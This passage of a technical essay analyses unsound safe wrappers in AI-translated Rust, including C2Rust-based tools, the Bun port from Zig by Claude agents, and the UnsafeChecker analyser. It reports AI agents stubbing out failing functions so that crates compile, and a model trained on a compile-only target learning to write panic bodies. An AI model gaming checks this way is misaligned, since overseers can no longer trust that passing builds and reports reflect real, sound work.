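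The `.libs` branch can never run, because `last` is either the text after the final slash or a text with no slash, and neither can end in `/.libs/`. The C code compares the seven bytes before the text that follows the final slash. Given `/src/.libs/lt-cat`, it finds `/.libs/` and sets the name to `cat`. The translation checks only `lt-cat` and keeps the whole path. This is an ordinary mistranslation, and a test would expose it only by running the program from a directory called `.libs`.

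The dead branch contains a memory error that an unusual file name would trigger. `to_string_lossy` normally returns a view of the original bytes, and a pointer into those stays valid as long as `argv0` does. If the bytes aren't valid UTF-8 (the text encoding that Rust strings use), it builds a corrected copy instead, which Rust frees when the function returns. `program_name` would then point into freed memory. The error is harmless today because the branch never runs, but a maintainer who fixed only the slash comparison would make it possible.

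Tadesse and colleagues print this function to argue that translators should use Rust's path library instead of cutting up strings by hand. They don't mention its missing `unsafe` mark or its dead branch. A third C2SaferRust function in the paper, `xrealloc`, is also public and safe and takes a raw pointer. They praise it for returning a null pointer where TranslationGym's version panics. The listing shows only that check, but if the rest resizes the block at the given address, as the C function does, safe code can pass it an address that never came from the allocator.

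### What Clippy should flag

Clippy's `not_unsafe_ptr_arg_deref` lint reports this fault, in which a public function dereferences a raw-pointer argument without being marked `unsafe`. Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.NOT_UNSAFE_PTR_ARG_DEREF*, which reproduces the Rust team's documentation, advises programmers never to disable the lint unless the report is definitely a false positive.

Both coreutils functions pass their argument to `from_ptr` instead of dereferencing it with `*`. The lint also covers this case. The expected output of the Rust Project's tests for Clippy includes an error for a function that passes its pointer to `ptr::read`, another unsafe function. The same output shows that the lint is an error by default. Clippy should therefore report an error for `set_program_name` but not for `dot_or_dotdot`, which is private. Tadesse and colleagues don't report whether it did.

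Exempting private functions makes some sense, because a module may maintain conditions for its own code, but the exemption also hides faults in public functions. Rust Project's *clippy_lints 0.0.212*, an old release of Clippy, documents that the lint misses a public function that passes its pointer to a private safe function for dereferencing. A public function that forwarded its argument to `dot_or_dotdot` would fit that description. The lint also misses pointers inside another value, such as a list of pointers.

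Another lint has the opposite effect. Clippy warned that a public unsafe function in C2Rust's output lacked a safety section in its documentation, and deleting `unsafe` removes that warning. An error should then appear if the function is public, like `set_program_name`, but not if it is private.

Tadesse and colleagues recommend keeping `unsafe` on a function unless it fully encapsulates the dangerous operation, and adding safety comments to code that wraps such an operation. For `dot_or_dotdot`, that means restoring the `unsafe` keyword, so safe code would need an unsafe block to call the function.

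### Keeping the old interface unsafe

Sim and colleagues built ENCRUST, a translator that follows the first half of this advice by design. It starts from C2Rust's output and has GPT-4o split each function in two. The outer function keeps the old name, the C signature and the `unsafe` mark. It converts the raw arguments to Rust types and calls an inner function that does the work. Applied to `dot_or_dotdot`, the pattern would give something like:

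```rust
fn dot_or_dotdot_safe(file_name: &CStr) -> bool {
    let b = file_name.to_bytes();
    b == b"." || b == b".." || b.starts_with(b"./") || b.starts_with(b"../")
}

unsafe extern "C" fn dot_or_dotdot(file_name: *const c_char) -> bool {
    let file_name = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(file_name) };
    dot_or_dotdot_safe(file_name)
}
```

The inner function is sound because safe code cannot produce an invalid `&CStr` without using an unsound function elsewhere. The null-pointer witness no longer compiles against either half.

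Functions that ENCRUST has not translated yet can go on calling the outer one, so the program still compiles and passes its tests after every step. A later pass deletes the outer functions where it can and moves the conversions, with their unsafe blocks, to the places that make the calls. Finally an agent with 17 tools works on what is left, such as global variables. On the seven coreutils programs, all three systems pass every test script, with these totals:

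| Count | C2Rust | C2SaferRust | ENCRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pointer dereferences | 3,471 | 2,716 | 1,489 |
| Unsafe lines | 50,668 | 38,947 | 25,724 |
| Calls inside unsafe code | 10,414 | 9,594 | 9,336 |
| Clippy warnings | 2,951 | 2,087 | 1,495 |

ENCRUST roughly halves the unsafe lines but reduces unsafe calls by only 10%, and it increases them in `cat` and `truncate`. This is partly because each conversion from a raw pointer is itself an unsafe call, and ENCRUST doesn't hide these calls.

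None of the rows measures soundness. The last one omits the relevant lint, because Sim and colleagues count lines of Clippy's output that begin with "warning", and `not_unsafe_ptr_arg_deref` produces an error. They also acknowledge that an inner function may still contain raw pointer operations or unchecked indexing, and that the agent doesn't revisit functions whose wrappers the earlier pass removed. When the agent translates a leftover function, it is told to remove `unsafe` from the signature, replace the raw pointers with safe types and confine any remaining unsafe operations to small commented blocks. It may keep `unsafe` on the signature where the function must interact with C. If it removed `unsafe` but failed to replace a pointer, the result could still compile and pass the tests.

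ENCRUST's treatment of C structures has a more definite problem. For a structure with raw pointers in it, the model writes a second structure with Rust types and a conversion that copies the data across. Sim and colleagues take care that the conversion copies C's memory and never takes ownership of it, since Rust would otherwise free memory that untranslated code still uses. But they specify the conversion as an implementation of `From`, a standard Rust trait whose method is safe, and Rust does not let an implementation add `unsafe` to a safe method. The following sketch uses a real coreutils structure and leaves out its other fields:

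```rust
let raw = quoting_options { left_quote: 8 as *const c_char, /* ... */ };
let copy = QuotingOptions::from(&raw);
```

Safe code can cast the number 8 to a pointer, and the conversion then reads a string from address 8. This follows from the prescribed pattern rather than from any output that Sim and colleagues published. An ordinary function marked `unsafe` would avoid the problem. Clippy's lint would not report it, because the pointer arrives in a field.

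## Bun's PathString and the erased lifetime

A pointer stored in a field also caused the best-known case of an unsound wrapper in translated code. The wrapper is in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 AI agents translated Bun into Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. The translation passed all of Bun's tests, but within days of the merge a user reported a short program with no `unsafe` that made the new code read freed memory.

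### Eleven days, 64 agents and a million assertions

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the project's own account of the port from Zig. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, the AI company that bought Bun in December 2025. He did much of the port with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He left Zig because of a long list of memory bugs. Safe Rust turns many of these into compiler errors, which he considers better feedback than a style guide.

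The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a mechanical conversion of it, and put off most of the work on `unsafe` code until after the first Rust release. He and Claude first wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then recorded how long the memory behind each field of every data structure had to live. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. When the code was complete enough to check, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through before moving on to failing tests.

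Early on, the agents were asked to get every crate to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with stubs. DepTrans learned to write similar `panic!` bodies when it was trained on a target that only measured compilation, but here a prompt was enough to produce stubs. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and within a few hours the agents stopped doing it.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests and 1,386,826 assertions. Sumner reports that all tests passed on every platform and that he checked by hand that none were being skipped. He merged the port on 14 May, eleven days after it began. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

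The pull request added 1,009,257 lines and received no approving review from a human, according to *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, an outside analysis that the GitHub user michaellady (2026) wrote with the help of five AI research agents. The analysis also lists changes to the tests in the last 48 hours, including one that recalibrated some stack-overflow tests to suit the Rust version. Sumner read much of the code next to the Zig original, but that isn't a full human review.

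The tests also had a more basic limit. A TypeScript test uses a feature of Bun and checks the result, but it can't call an internal Rust function with arbitrary arguments or control when Rust code frees a buffer. The shell scripts that tested coreutils had the same limit.

Agents did the port, working against a compiler and a test suite. Sumner doesn't describe training a model for it, with or without a penalty for `unsafe`. There was some pressure to reduce `unsafe`, since that was one aim of the several cleanup workflows he ran before the merge. But nothing connects those workflows to the function in the bug report. A plain copying error would explain the bug just as well, since Zig, like C, has no `unsafe` keyword.

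### What the type forgot

A lifetime is the part of a program during which a reference is valid. The compiler works most lifetimes out by itself, and signatures name them where it needs help:

```rust
fn file_name<'a>(path: &'a [u8]) -> &'a [u8]
```

Here `&[u8]` is a slice, a reference made up of the address and length of a run of bytes. The lifetime `'a` appears on both the parameter and the result, so the compiler treats the result as a reference into `path` and rejects any caller that frees the path and then uses the file name.

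Lifetimes exist only during compilation. The running program holds just the address and the length, and if code copies these two numbers into ordinary fields, the compiler loses track of where they came from. Bun's `PathString`, a type for file paths, did this. In simplified form:

```rust
pub struct PathString {
    ptr: *const u8,
    len: usize,
}

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(s: &[u8]) -> PathString {
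        PathString { ptr: s.as_ptr(), len: s.len() }
    }

    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
    }
}
```

`init` splits a slice into an address and a length, and `slice` rebuilds it with the standard library's `from_raw_parts`. Like `CStr::from_ptr`, `from_raw_parts` is an unsafe function because it cannot check that the address it receives is valid. `slice` doesn't name a lifetime, so by default Rust lets the result last as long as the borrow of `self`. The compiler therefore checks that the `PathString` still exists, but not whether the bytes it points to do.

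Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks*, an AI-generated summary of the bug report, gives the steps that trigger the error. Written out, they make this witness:

```rust
fn main() {
    let buffer = b"src/index.ts".to_vec().into_boxed_slice(); // 1
    let path = PathString::init(&buffer);                     // 2
    drop(buffer);                                             // 3
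    println!("{:?}", path.slice());                           // 4
}
```

1. The program allocates twelve bytes, which `buffer` owns.
2. `init` borrows them and copies out the address and the length. Its return type mentions no lifetime, so as far as the compiler knows the borrow ends when `init` returns.
3. `drop` frees the bytes. The compiler would refuse this if anything still borrowed them, but it has no record of a borrow.
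4. `slice` builds a reference to the freed memory and `println!` reads through it.

The program compiles without a warning, whereas an ordinary slice in place of the `PathString` would stop it from compiling, because the third line frees memory that the fourth still uses. The program may print the right path, since freeing memory doesn't usually erase it at once, but it prints whatever is there now if the block has been reused. Miri tracks which memory is still allocated, so it reports the error when it runs the program.

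The mistake is in `init`, a function without unsafe code, as with `make_room` in `Vec`. A reviewer who reads only `slice` sees a pointer and a length that came from a real slice, and has to check separately how long that slice lived.

Sumner shows an error of this kind that the port's reviewing agents caught in code that compiled cleanly. A function passed a pipe object to libuv, a C library for input and output, to be closed. libuv closes the pipe a moment later, but Rust freed the object at the end of the block, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The fix stopped Rust from freeing the object there. In Sumner's condensed code, the call to `close` needs no unsafe block. If the real method is also not marked unsafe, it is an unsound wrapper, and the fix corrected one caller without changing the method's signature.

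The reviewers had less reason to object to `PathString`. At least in the trial run, they were asked to check that each Rust file behaved like the original Zig file and followed the two guides, and a faithful copy of a dangerous type meets the first requirement.

### Marking the danger or letting the compiler check it

According to Abhay's KB's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary of the discussion, a pull request (a proposed change to the code) offered to mark `init` as unsafe:

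```rust
/// # Safety
/// The bytes behind `s` must stay allocated and unchanged for as long
/// as anyone uses this `PathString` or a slice obtained from it.
pub unsafe fn init(s: &[u8]) -> PathString { /* as before */ }
```

The witness no longer compiles, because its second line now needs an unsafe block. Marking the constructor `unsafe` is enough, even though the dangerous operation is in `slice`, because the fields are private in the sketch. Every `PathString` therefore comes from the constructor, whose caller is responsible for meeting the condition.

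That condition is awkward to accept, however, because it concerns everything that happens to the value later, which the function that calls `init` often doesn't control. For example, a safe function that receives a slice, calls `init` inside an unsafe block and returns the result has the same problem as the old `init`. An agent that works through compiler errors one at a time could easily write a dozen such functions, and each would look like a repaired call.

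The alternative is to keep the lifetime in the type:

```rust
pub struct PathString<'a> {
    ptr: *const u8,
    len: usize,
    source: PhantomData<&'a [u8]>,
}

impl<'a> PathString<'a> {
    pub fn init(s: &'a [u8]) -> PathString<'a> {
        PathString { ptr: s.as_ptr(), len: s.len(), source: PhantomData }
    }

    pub fn slice(&self) -> &'a [u8] {
        unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
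    }
}
```

`PhantomData` takes up no memory, but it makes the compiler treat the type as if it contained a reference with lifetime `'a`. The borrow from step 2 now lasts until the last use of `path`, so the compiler rejects the `drop` in step 3. `init` can stay safe, so callers need no unsafe blocks, and runtime behavior doesn't change.

If `PathString` has a lifetime parameter, every structure that stores one needs a lifetime parameter too, and safe Rust has no ordinary way to keep a buffer and a `PathString` that points into it in the same structure. When a structure must hold both, `PathString` can own a copy of its bytes, which is simple and sound but requires an allocation and a copy for each path.

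### The audit of 21 May

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit of the port, labelled as AI-generated. It found 13,365 unsafe blocks. About two thirds of them come from three causes: performance, patterns carried over from Zig, and calls across the boundary to C and C++.

The audit's standard for progress is stricter than any of the unsafe counts used to score translators. A block counts as fixed only if safe code can no longer cause UB in a release build. Wrappers that merely hide the invariant (the condition that the unsafe code relies on) don't qualify, so the original `PathString` was never a fix, although it let its callers avoid `unsafe`. Debug assertions don't qualify either, because release builds leave them out. One of the Bun port's 19 known regressions had come from a necessary function call that the agents put inside a `debug_assert!`, so it ran in debug builds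 but not in release builds.

The plan that follows has eight steps. The first and most urgent step repairs safe functions that are already unsound, and Bun expects it to leave the number of unsafe sites unchanged. The other seven would move about 9,300 sites to safe code and leave around 4,000 unsafe.

Anyone can repeat the count of 13,365, since Bun publishes the search command. The forecasts are less certain because only the four largest of the fifteen patterns were measured site by site, and the rest are estimates. Two classifiers judged sampled sites independently, and an adjudicator read the code to settle disagreements. If the classifiers were similar language models, they may also have made the same mistakes.

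The number of safe functions that the audit flagged would be more useful for judging soundness. Bun's raw data lists these functions, each with a sequence of calls claimed to trigger the fault, but the headline figures don't include the total. A claimed sequence is also not a witness until someone has confirmed that it works.

Sumner's *picohttp*, a pull request of the same date, is a clearer example of a repair. It concerns `Header`, which stores the name and value of an HTTP header as addresses into the buffer that held the request. `Header` had the same fault as `PathString`. Safe code could create a `Header` from a temporary vector, let Rust free the vector, and then call `name()`. The branch name contains "s0-1", which suggests that this was the first item of the audit's first step.

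The pull request gives `Header` a lifetime parameter, and the example stops compiling. Three `clone` functions that had been safe become unsafe, because their results point into a buffer that the compiler can't connect to them. Code that really does need to keep a header beyond the borrow must now call an unsafe function named `detach_lifetime` and explain why in a comment. Sumner counted `unsafe` before and after:

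| Code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `picohttp` itself | 22 | 29 |
| HTTP client | 201 | 208 |
| WebSocket client | 178 | 181 |
| Signing of storage requests | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 406 | 436 |

The compiled code for `Header` is unchanged, and safe code can do less damage with it. Yet the `unsafe` count rises by 30, because places that had silently dropped the lifetime must now mark this with `unsafe`. Under the invented penalty of 0.01 per occurrence, this repair would reduce the reward, whose maximum is 1, by 0.30.

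By 8 July the port contained about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, according to Sumner, with about 4% of its lines inside unsafe blocks. That is close to the figure for May, and it doesn't show whether the team had repaired many unsound functions or few. Sumner mentions eleven rounds of AI security review since the merge, continuous random testing of the parsers, and Miri runs on a growing part of the code, but he doesn't say how many of the flagged functions had been repaired.

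Repairs of this kind can also go wrong. michaellady describes a set of fixes for 36 security problems in the merged port, from which the team had to drop three automatic ones. One introduced a new use-after-free. Another repeated the lifetime extension problem by storing a view of temporary bytes in a field whose type requires them to last for the whole run of the program.

### Whether it matters if today's callers behave

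There is a reasonable case that `PathString` is no cause for alarm. The bug report contained a program written to break it, not a crash in Bun. If every existing caller keeps its buffer alive, nothing goes wrong, and under Tolnay's view of handwritten code, the repair would be correct but not urgent. Bun's users write JavaScript and can't call `PathString`.

The Zig version had the same hazard, because Zig has no lifetimes to stop a caller from freeing the buffer too early. Elsewhere, Rust made an inherited mistake less harmful. One off-by-one error carried over from the Zig code caused a panic in Rust. In Zig, it could have written past the end of an array, because Bun's usual builds for macOS and Linux left out bounds checks.

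That comparison holds for `PathString`, but only partly for the port as a whole. When a Rust method takes `&mut self`, the compiler may assume that nothing else will touch the object during the call, so it may reuse a value it has already read. Zig's pointers come with no such guarantee. If the method calls back into JavaScript and the JavaScript changes the object, the Rust version can keep using the old value where the Zig version would have read the new one. According to michaellady, the project's own search for this problem began with 277 suspicious places, and reading the machine code confirmed that 23 of them were miscompiled. One was still there two days after the merge.

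The best defence is that large ports have to happen in stages. Changing the design and the language at once would have made it impossible to compare the new code with the old, and one would expect to clean up something like `PathString` later. C2Rust's users work in much the same way, but the `unsafe` marks in its output show what remains to be done. Someone who searches Bun's code for unsafe functions won't find the original `init`, which still needed work, because its signature isn't marked `unsafe`.

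The missing mark matters most to whoever calls the function next. Jiacai Liu, a critic of the port, argues in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* that agents preserve what each function does on its own but miss conditions that span several functions and aren't recorded in any test. One such condition is how long a path's buffer has to live. Rust's compiler can enforce it if the types express it, and Sumner's reason for the port was to get that kind of error from the compiler. With the unsound signature, a developer who frees the buffer too early gets no more help from the compiler than in Zig. Agents that use compiler errors as their list of things to fix get no help either, because the compiler doesn't report this mistake.

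It is also hard to know whether all existing callers are correct. When `Header` gained a lifetime, Sumner found code that kept headers longer than the type now allowed. One structure stored a header whose value belonged to the caller, and nothing required that value to last as long as the structure. Elsewhere, lists of headers still held old addresses after the program had reused the memory, which was harmless only because the code read the headers before the reuse. These cases don't prove that Bun ever read freed memory, but the old signatures gave programmers no reason to check how long the data lived.

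The argument from stages also holds only for a limited time. When the audit came out, the port hadn't shipped in a released build. Anthropic began shipping it in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 17 June. Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy when the newest public release was still 1.3.14. Bun 1.4 was then released publicly, and its announcement, which Willison later quoted, included the rewrite.

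The dispute also came up in the review of the `Header` repair. CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, objected to `build_request`, a public safe function in the HTTP client. The function returns a request typed as valid for the whole run of the program, although the request points into buffers that may not last that long. A caller could therefore keep the request after the buffers were gone. Sumner replied that the function had worked this way before the pull request and that changing it was a separate job, which was reasonable for one pull request. CodeRabbit then saved an instruction for future reviews not to flag the function, on the grounds that the extended lifetime is safe because the buffers live as long as the client.

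## Bytes reinterpreted as another type, and the UnsafeChecker analyser

`PathString` returned bytes of the right type, though possibly after the program had freed them. A function can also return bytes that are still allocated, but as a type they don't fit. C programmers reinterpret bytes with an ordinary cast. Rust has several ways to do it, with conditions that a translator can easily miss.

### Three ways to relabel bytes

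```rust
let a: u32 = unsafe { std::mem::transmute(1.5_f32) };

let bytes = [0_u8; 8];
let p = bytes.as_ptr() as *const u64;
let b: u64 = unsafe { std::ptr::read(p) };
```

`transmute` returns a value's bytes unchanged as another type, so here the 32 bits of a floating-point number become an integer. The pointer cast in the third statement only changes the type the compiler expects at an address. It needs no unsafe block because it reads nothing, and it performs no checks. `ptr::read` then copies eight bytes from that address into a new `u64` and leaves the original in place.

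Relabelling bytes is free of UB only if four things are true:

- Size: there are enough bytes for the new type.
- Alignment: the address suits the new type. A `u64` usually needs a multiple of 8.
- Valid bit pattern: the bytes form a value that the new type allows. Any four bytes are a valid `u32`, but a `bool` allows only two of the 256 possible bytes, and a reference must point to live data.
- Unique ownership: if the value owns memory, only one copy of it remains in use.

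With `transmute`, the compiler rejects types of different sizes, aligns the result correctly, and treats the original as moved so the program can't use it again. The programmer must still ensure that the bit pattern is valid for the new type, and must also ensure the other conditions if the value is itself a pointer. With `ptr::read`, the programmer must ensure all four conditions. The snippet above violates the alignment condition on some runs, because an array of bytes may start at any address.

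C code can reinterpret bytes as another type in one line. A network program can receive a packet into an array of bytes, cast the array's address with `struct header *h = (struct header *)buf;` and read the fields. Functions that must work for every type, such as a sort, take a `void *`, which is an address without a type, and cast it back inside. Rust has safe equivalents for single numbers, such as `f32::to_bits`. For a whole structure, the translator must build each field separately or use a library, whereas a pointer cast reproduces the C line almost word for word and gives the same output.

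A faithful copy can even add a fault that the C program didn't have. C doesn't free memory automatically, so two copies of a structure can safely share a block of memory unless the program calls `free` on both. Rust frees what a value owns when the value goes out of scope, so it frees the shared block once for each copy.

Unions create the same temptation. Suppose a C program keeps a flag in a byte, where any value except zero means true, and the byte shares its storage with something else. A translator might write:

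```rust
pub union Slot { pub byte: u8, pub flag: bool }

pub fn is_set(s: &Slot) -> bool {
    unsafe { s.flag }
}
```

Safe code may initialize a union through any of its fields, so `is_set(&Slot { byte: 2 })` is a witness. Returning `s.byte != 0` would be sound, though it also needs an unsafe block.

### `copy_struct`

The best worked example comes from people, not from a translator. `remoteprocess` is a handwritten Rust library for inspecting other running programs. Its method `copy_struct` reads a value of any type from another process. Yin and colleagues print it, and it looks roughly like this:

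```rust
fn copy_struct<T>(&self, addr: usize) -> Result<T, Error> {
    // 1. make a buffer of the right size
    let mut data = vec![0; size_of::<T>()];
    // 2. fill it from the other process
    self.read(addr, &mut data)?;
    // 3. treat the bytes as a T
    Ok(unsafe { ptr::read(data.as_ptr() as *const T) })
}
```

The second step may be fine. docs.rs' *Struct remoteprocess::Process* documents `read` as a safe method that takes a plain number as the address and copies bytes into an existing buffer. Operating systems normally return an error for a bad address in another process, and the `?` passes it on. The third step is the problem, because the caller chooses `T` and the signature accepts every type.

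Yin and colleagues give a witness, shortened here. It reads from the program's own memory, which the library also allows:

```rust
struct Victim(String);

fn main() {
    let victim = Victim(String::from("on the heap"));
    let addr = &victim as *const Victim as usize;
    let _copy: Victim = LocalProcess.copy_struct(addr).unwrap();
}
```

A `String` consists of an address, a capacity and a length, and the text is in a separate block of memory. On a 64-bit machine these take up 24 bytes, so `copy_struct` allocates a 24-byte buffer. The buffer is a `Vec<u8>`, which is only guaranteed an alignment of 1, but a `String` needs 8. If the buffer starts at an address that isn't a multiple of 8, `ptr::read` is already UB.

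If the address is suitable, `_copy` holds the same three numbers as `victim`, including the address of the text. Rust drops local variables in reverse order at the end of `main`, so it frees the text when it drops `_copy` and again when it drops `victim`. Reading a `String` from a different process would also be a problem, because its address refers to that process's memory and Rust would try to free a block that this program never allocated.

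A third fault, which Yin and colleagues don't list, is that `copy_struct` can return a value whose bit pattern is invalid for its type. For example, `copy_struct::<bool>` returns an invalid `bool` when it reads a byte that contains 2. The bit pattern is the only problem in this case, because a `bool` is one byte, so it can't be misaligned, and it owns no memory.

The obvious test finds none of this:

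```rust
#[test]
fn reads_a_number() {
    let n: u32 = 42;
    let addr = &n as *const u32 as usize;
    let copy: u32 = LocalProcess.copy_struct(addr).unwrap();
    assert_eq!(copy, 42);
}
```

Every pattern of 32 bits is a valid `u32`, and a `u32` owns no resources, so duplicating it is harmless. Memory allocators on common 64-bit systems usually return addresses that are multiples of 16, even when the program requests a smaller alignment, and those addresses are aligned for a `u32`. The test would need to use a different type to fail, but people mostly vary the values.

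A sound version restricts `T` and stops relying on the buffer's alignment:

```rust
/// # Safety
/// Every pattern of bytes must be a valid value of this type.
pub unsafe trait AnyBytes: Copy {}
unsafe impl AnyBytes for u32 {}
unsafe impl AnyBytes for u64 {}

fn copy_struct<T: AnyBytes>(&self, addr: usize) -> Result<T, Error> {
    let mut data = vec![0; size_of::<T>()];
    self.read(addr, &mut data)?;
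    Ok(unsafe { ptr::read_unaligned(data.as_ptr() as *const T) })
}
```

`Copy` marks types that a program may duplicate byte by byte, so requiring it rules out `String`. `bool` and shared references are also `Copy`, so the code needs an extra trait, whose implementer must ensure that each type is safe to read this way. The libraries bytemuck and zerocopy provide such traits. `read_unaligned` works like `ptr::read` but doesn't require an aligned address. All this assumes that `read` is sound. If it copies directly from the address when the target process is the program itself, any safe caller can pass an invalid address, and restricting `T` doesn't help.

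One could instead mark `copy_struct` as `unsafe` and document the conditions on `T`. The `ptr::read` would still have to change, since the caller doesn't control where the buffer is placed and so can't promise that it is aligned. A similar library, `process-memory`, does mark its typed read as `unsafe`, and the example in docs.rs' *Crate process_memory* calls it in an unsafe block. The library's type for a program's own memory accepts only `Copy` types and checks for null pointers, but the comments in docs.rs' *process-memory 0.4.0* warn that these checks don't guarantee safety.

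`ptr::read` causes similar trouble elsewhere in handwritten Rust. The key iterator in the `emap` map library checks whether a slot is occupied by copying its contents into a temporary variable. Rust then drops the temporary and frees whatever the stored value owned. The slot is still marked as full, so the next lookup returns freed memory. In `doubly`, a linked list, `pop_back` copies out the last value and then frees the node together with the value inside it, so a caller who pops a `String` gets one that Rust has already freed. Neither fault shows up when the collection holds integers.

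The faulty function in `multiversx_chain_vm` is even harder to catch by testing, because it lends a duplicate of a value to a caller-supplied function, and the double free occurs only if that function panics.

### Helper numbers in Linux kernel programs

The closest evidence for translated code comes from eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel to filter network packets or record events. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates them from C into Rust with Aya, a Rust library for eBPF.

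An eBPF program asks the kernel for services through numbered helper functions. The usual C headers declare a helper by casting its number to a function pointer, and the compiler turns a call through that pointer into the right kernel call. Aya offers typed functions for most of this. Some translations ignored them and rebuilt the C trick:

```rust
transmute::<usize, unsafe extern "C" fn() -> u64>(5)
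```

Helper number 5 returns the time in nanoseconds. The compiler can't check that this helper exists, takes no arguments and returns a `u64`, so a wrong number or argument list would also compile.

Dasu and colleagues don't report whether these transmutes sat behind safe signatures. The resulting pointer has an unsafe function type, so calling it requires an unsafe block, but the function containing that block could be declared safe or unsafe. Even a safe function wouldn't necessarily be unsound. For example, callers can't misuse a function `now()` that always calls helper 5 with the right signature. The transmutes therefore show that models reproduce C's casts in Rust, but they aren't confirmed examples of unsound wrappers.

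The same paper reports a closer case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrapped the unsafe helper `bpf_probe_read_kernel`, which copies a value out of kernel memory, in a safe function and called that function everywhere. As with `view`, this lowers the number of unsafe operations. GPT-5.4's translations averaged 6.2 to 9.5, depending on the setup, while those of the other models averaged 17.9 to 30.3.

The paper doesn't print the details that determine whether that wrapper is sound. The kernel returns an error for a bad address, so a version that returns only integers could be sound. But Aya's own function is generic, and if GPT-5.4's wrapper also accepts every type, it has the same problem as `copy_struct`, because a caller can ask for a `bool`.

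The average was just as low (6.3) when GPT-5.4 worked as an ordinary coding agent, outside Heimdall and without its safety check. Models therefore seem to write wrappers more out of habit than in response to a score, though earlier training may have rewarded the habit.

Heimdall works in six stages. A model translates the program from C to Rust, and the Rust compiler and the kernel's verifier must accept the result. After a safety check, Heimdall runs the compiled C and Rust programs symbolically, with unknowns in place of concrete inputs, and a solver looks for an input on which they differ. If the solver finds one, the model decides whether it reveals a bug in the C code or a mistake in the translation.

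The safety check strips the comments from the Rust source and searches the rest for forbidden constructs, using text matches, regular expressions and a few rules that combine several patterns. Among other things, it rejects transmuted helper numbers, handwritten declarations of helpers, ignored error results and raw reads of configuration values. When it finds a match, it sends the translation back with the rule's name and the place in the code.

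In a sample of 152 translations, ten either rebuilt the raw helper interface or read a string with a fixed length, which can copy neighbouring memory. Transmutes were therefore rare, appearing in at most those ten. Twenty-one translations ignored a possible error, and nearly half read configuration values in the forbidden way.

In a comparison on 51 programs, coding agents working without Heimdall's tools produced Rust that compiled for every program, but only two to six of the translations, depending on the model, passed all three of the kernel verifier, the safety check and the equivalence check. With the tools, 35 to 50 of the same models' translations passed. On the full set of 115 programs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 109 translations that Heimdall proved equivalent to the C, at an average cost of about $3 each. The work also uncovered nine bugs in the original C programs, two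 of which leaked kernel addresses.

An equivalence proof is much stronger evidence than a test suite that a translation behaves like the original. But it compares whole programs from their entry points, so it would also pass the unsound `hex_digit`. The published safety rules don't forbid wrapping an approved helper in a safe function either. Dasu and colleagues describe the rules as hand-picked and unable to anticipate problems not yet encountered.

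### How UnsafeChecker follows the bytes

Yin and colleagues built UnsafeChecker, a static analyser, to check whether *any* safe caller could cause UB. It examines MIR, the compiler's simplified form of the code, without running the program.

The analysis starts at each public function and assumes that the arguments are valid, that owned values don't overlap, and that local variables are still uninitialised. Lengths stay symbolic, so a vector has some length *κ* and an unchecked index has to be provably below it. UnsafeChecker then steps through the function and updates three sets of facts:

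- Ownership: which objects each pointer may point to, which heap memory each object must free, and which objects claim the same memory.
- Validity: whether each object may be live, uninitialised, moved, dropped or deliberately forgotten. An object can have several of these states at once, if different branches of the code lead to different results.
- Layout: for each pointer, the guaranteed size of the block, the possible range of offsets into it, the alignment, and whether the pointer may be null.

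Where two branches meet, the analysis keeps what holds on both. If one branch guarantees 16 bytes and the other 8, it assumes 8. If a value is live on one branch and dropped on the other, it records both states. It analyses a called function as if it were inlined at the call, to a default depth of three. Beyond that depth, or where the function's code isn't available, it assumes the call may have changed anything it could reach.

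UnsafeChecker checks single operations for errors such as a read outside a memory block or a second free. It also checks everything that escapes to the caller when a function returns, and these checks matter most for wrappers. There it reports two values that own the same memory, two references to the same place if at least one allows writing, a pointer to invalid memory, or a `Vec` whose address, length and capacity are inconsistent.

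For `copy_struct`, UnsafeChecker records the buffer's size as `size_of::<T>()` and its alignment as 1. The cast changes the pointer's type but not the buffer's recorded size or alignment, so at `ptr::read` the guaranteed alignment is still 1, which isn't enough for an arbitrary `T`. The read also creates a new owner and links it to the owners of whatever the pointer may refer to. The same resource then has two live owners, which triggers the second alert if `T` isn't `Copy`.

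None of the three sets of facts records which bit patterns a type allows. Yin and colleagues restrict this part of the rules to pointers and allocations, apart from a separate check for invalid UTF-8. If someone repaired `copy_struct` with `read_unaligned` and a plain `Copy` bound, the analyser would no longer report anything, but the invalid `bool` would remain.

### What it finds and what it misses

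Yin and colleagues tested four analysers on 46 known vulnerabilities from RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust libraries. The vulnerabilities contain 53 separate bugs. MirChecker analyses numbers and general errors, SafeDrop checks for memory freed too early or twice, and Rudra matches code against risky patterns.

| Analyser | Vulnerabilities found (of 46) | Bugs found (of 53) | Alerts | Correct alerts |
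|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirChecker | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| SafeDrop | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Rudra | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| UnsafeChecker | 32 | 36 | 124 | 64 |

UnsafeChecker found far more vulnerabilities than the other three tools, and 51.6% of its alerts were correct. However, the comparison favours it, because Yin and colleagues chose vulnerabilities within its scope, cut the code down to small examples, and left out Rudra's own benchmark, which includes kinds of bugs that UnsafeChecker doesn't cover. Of the 36 vulnerabilities it found, 19 were out-of-bounds errors, and the other tools found none of that kind.

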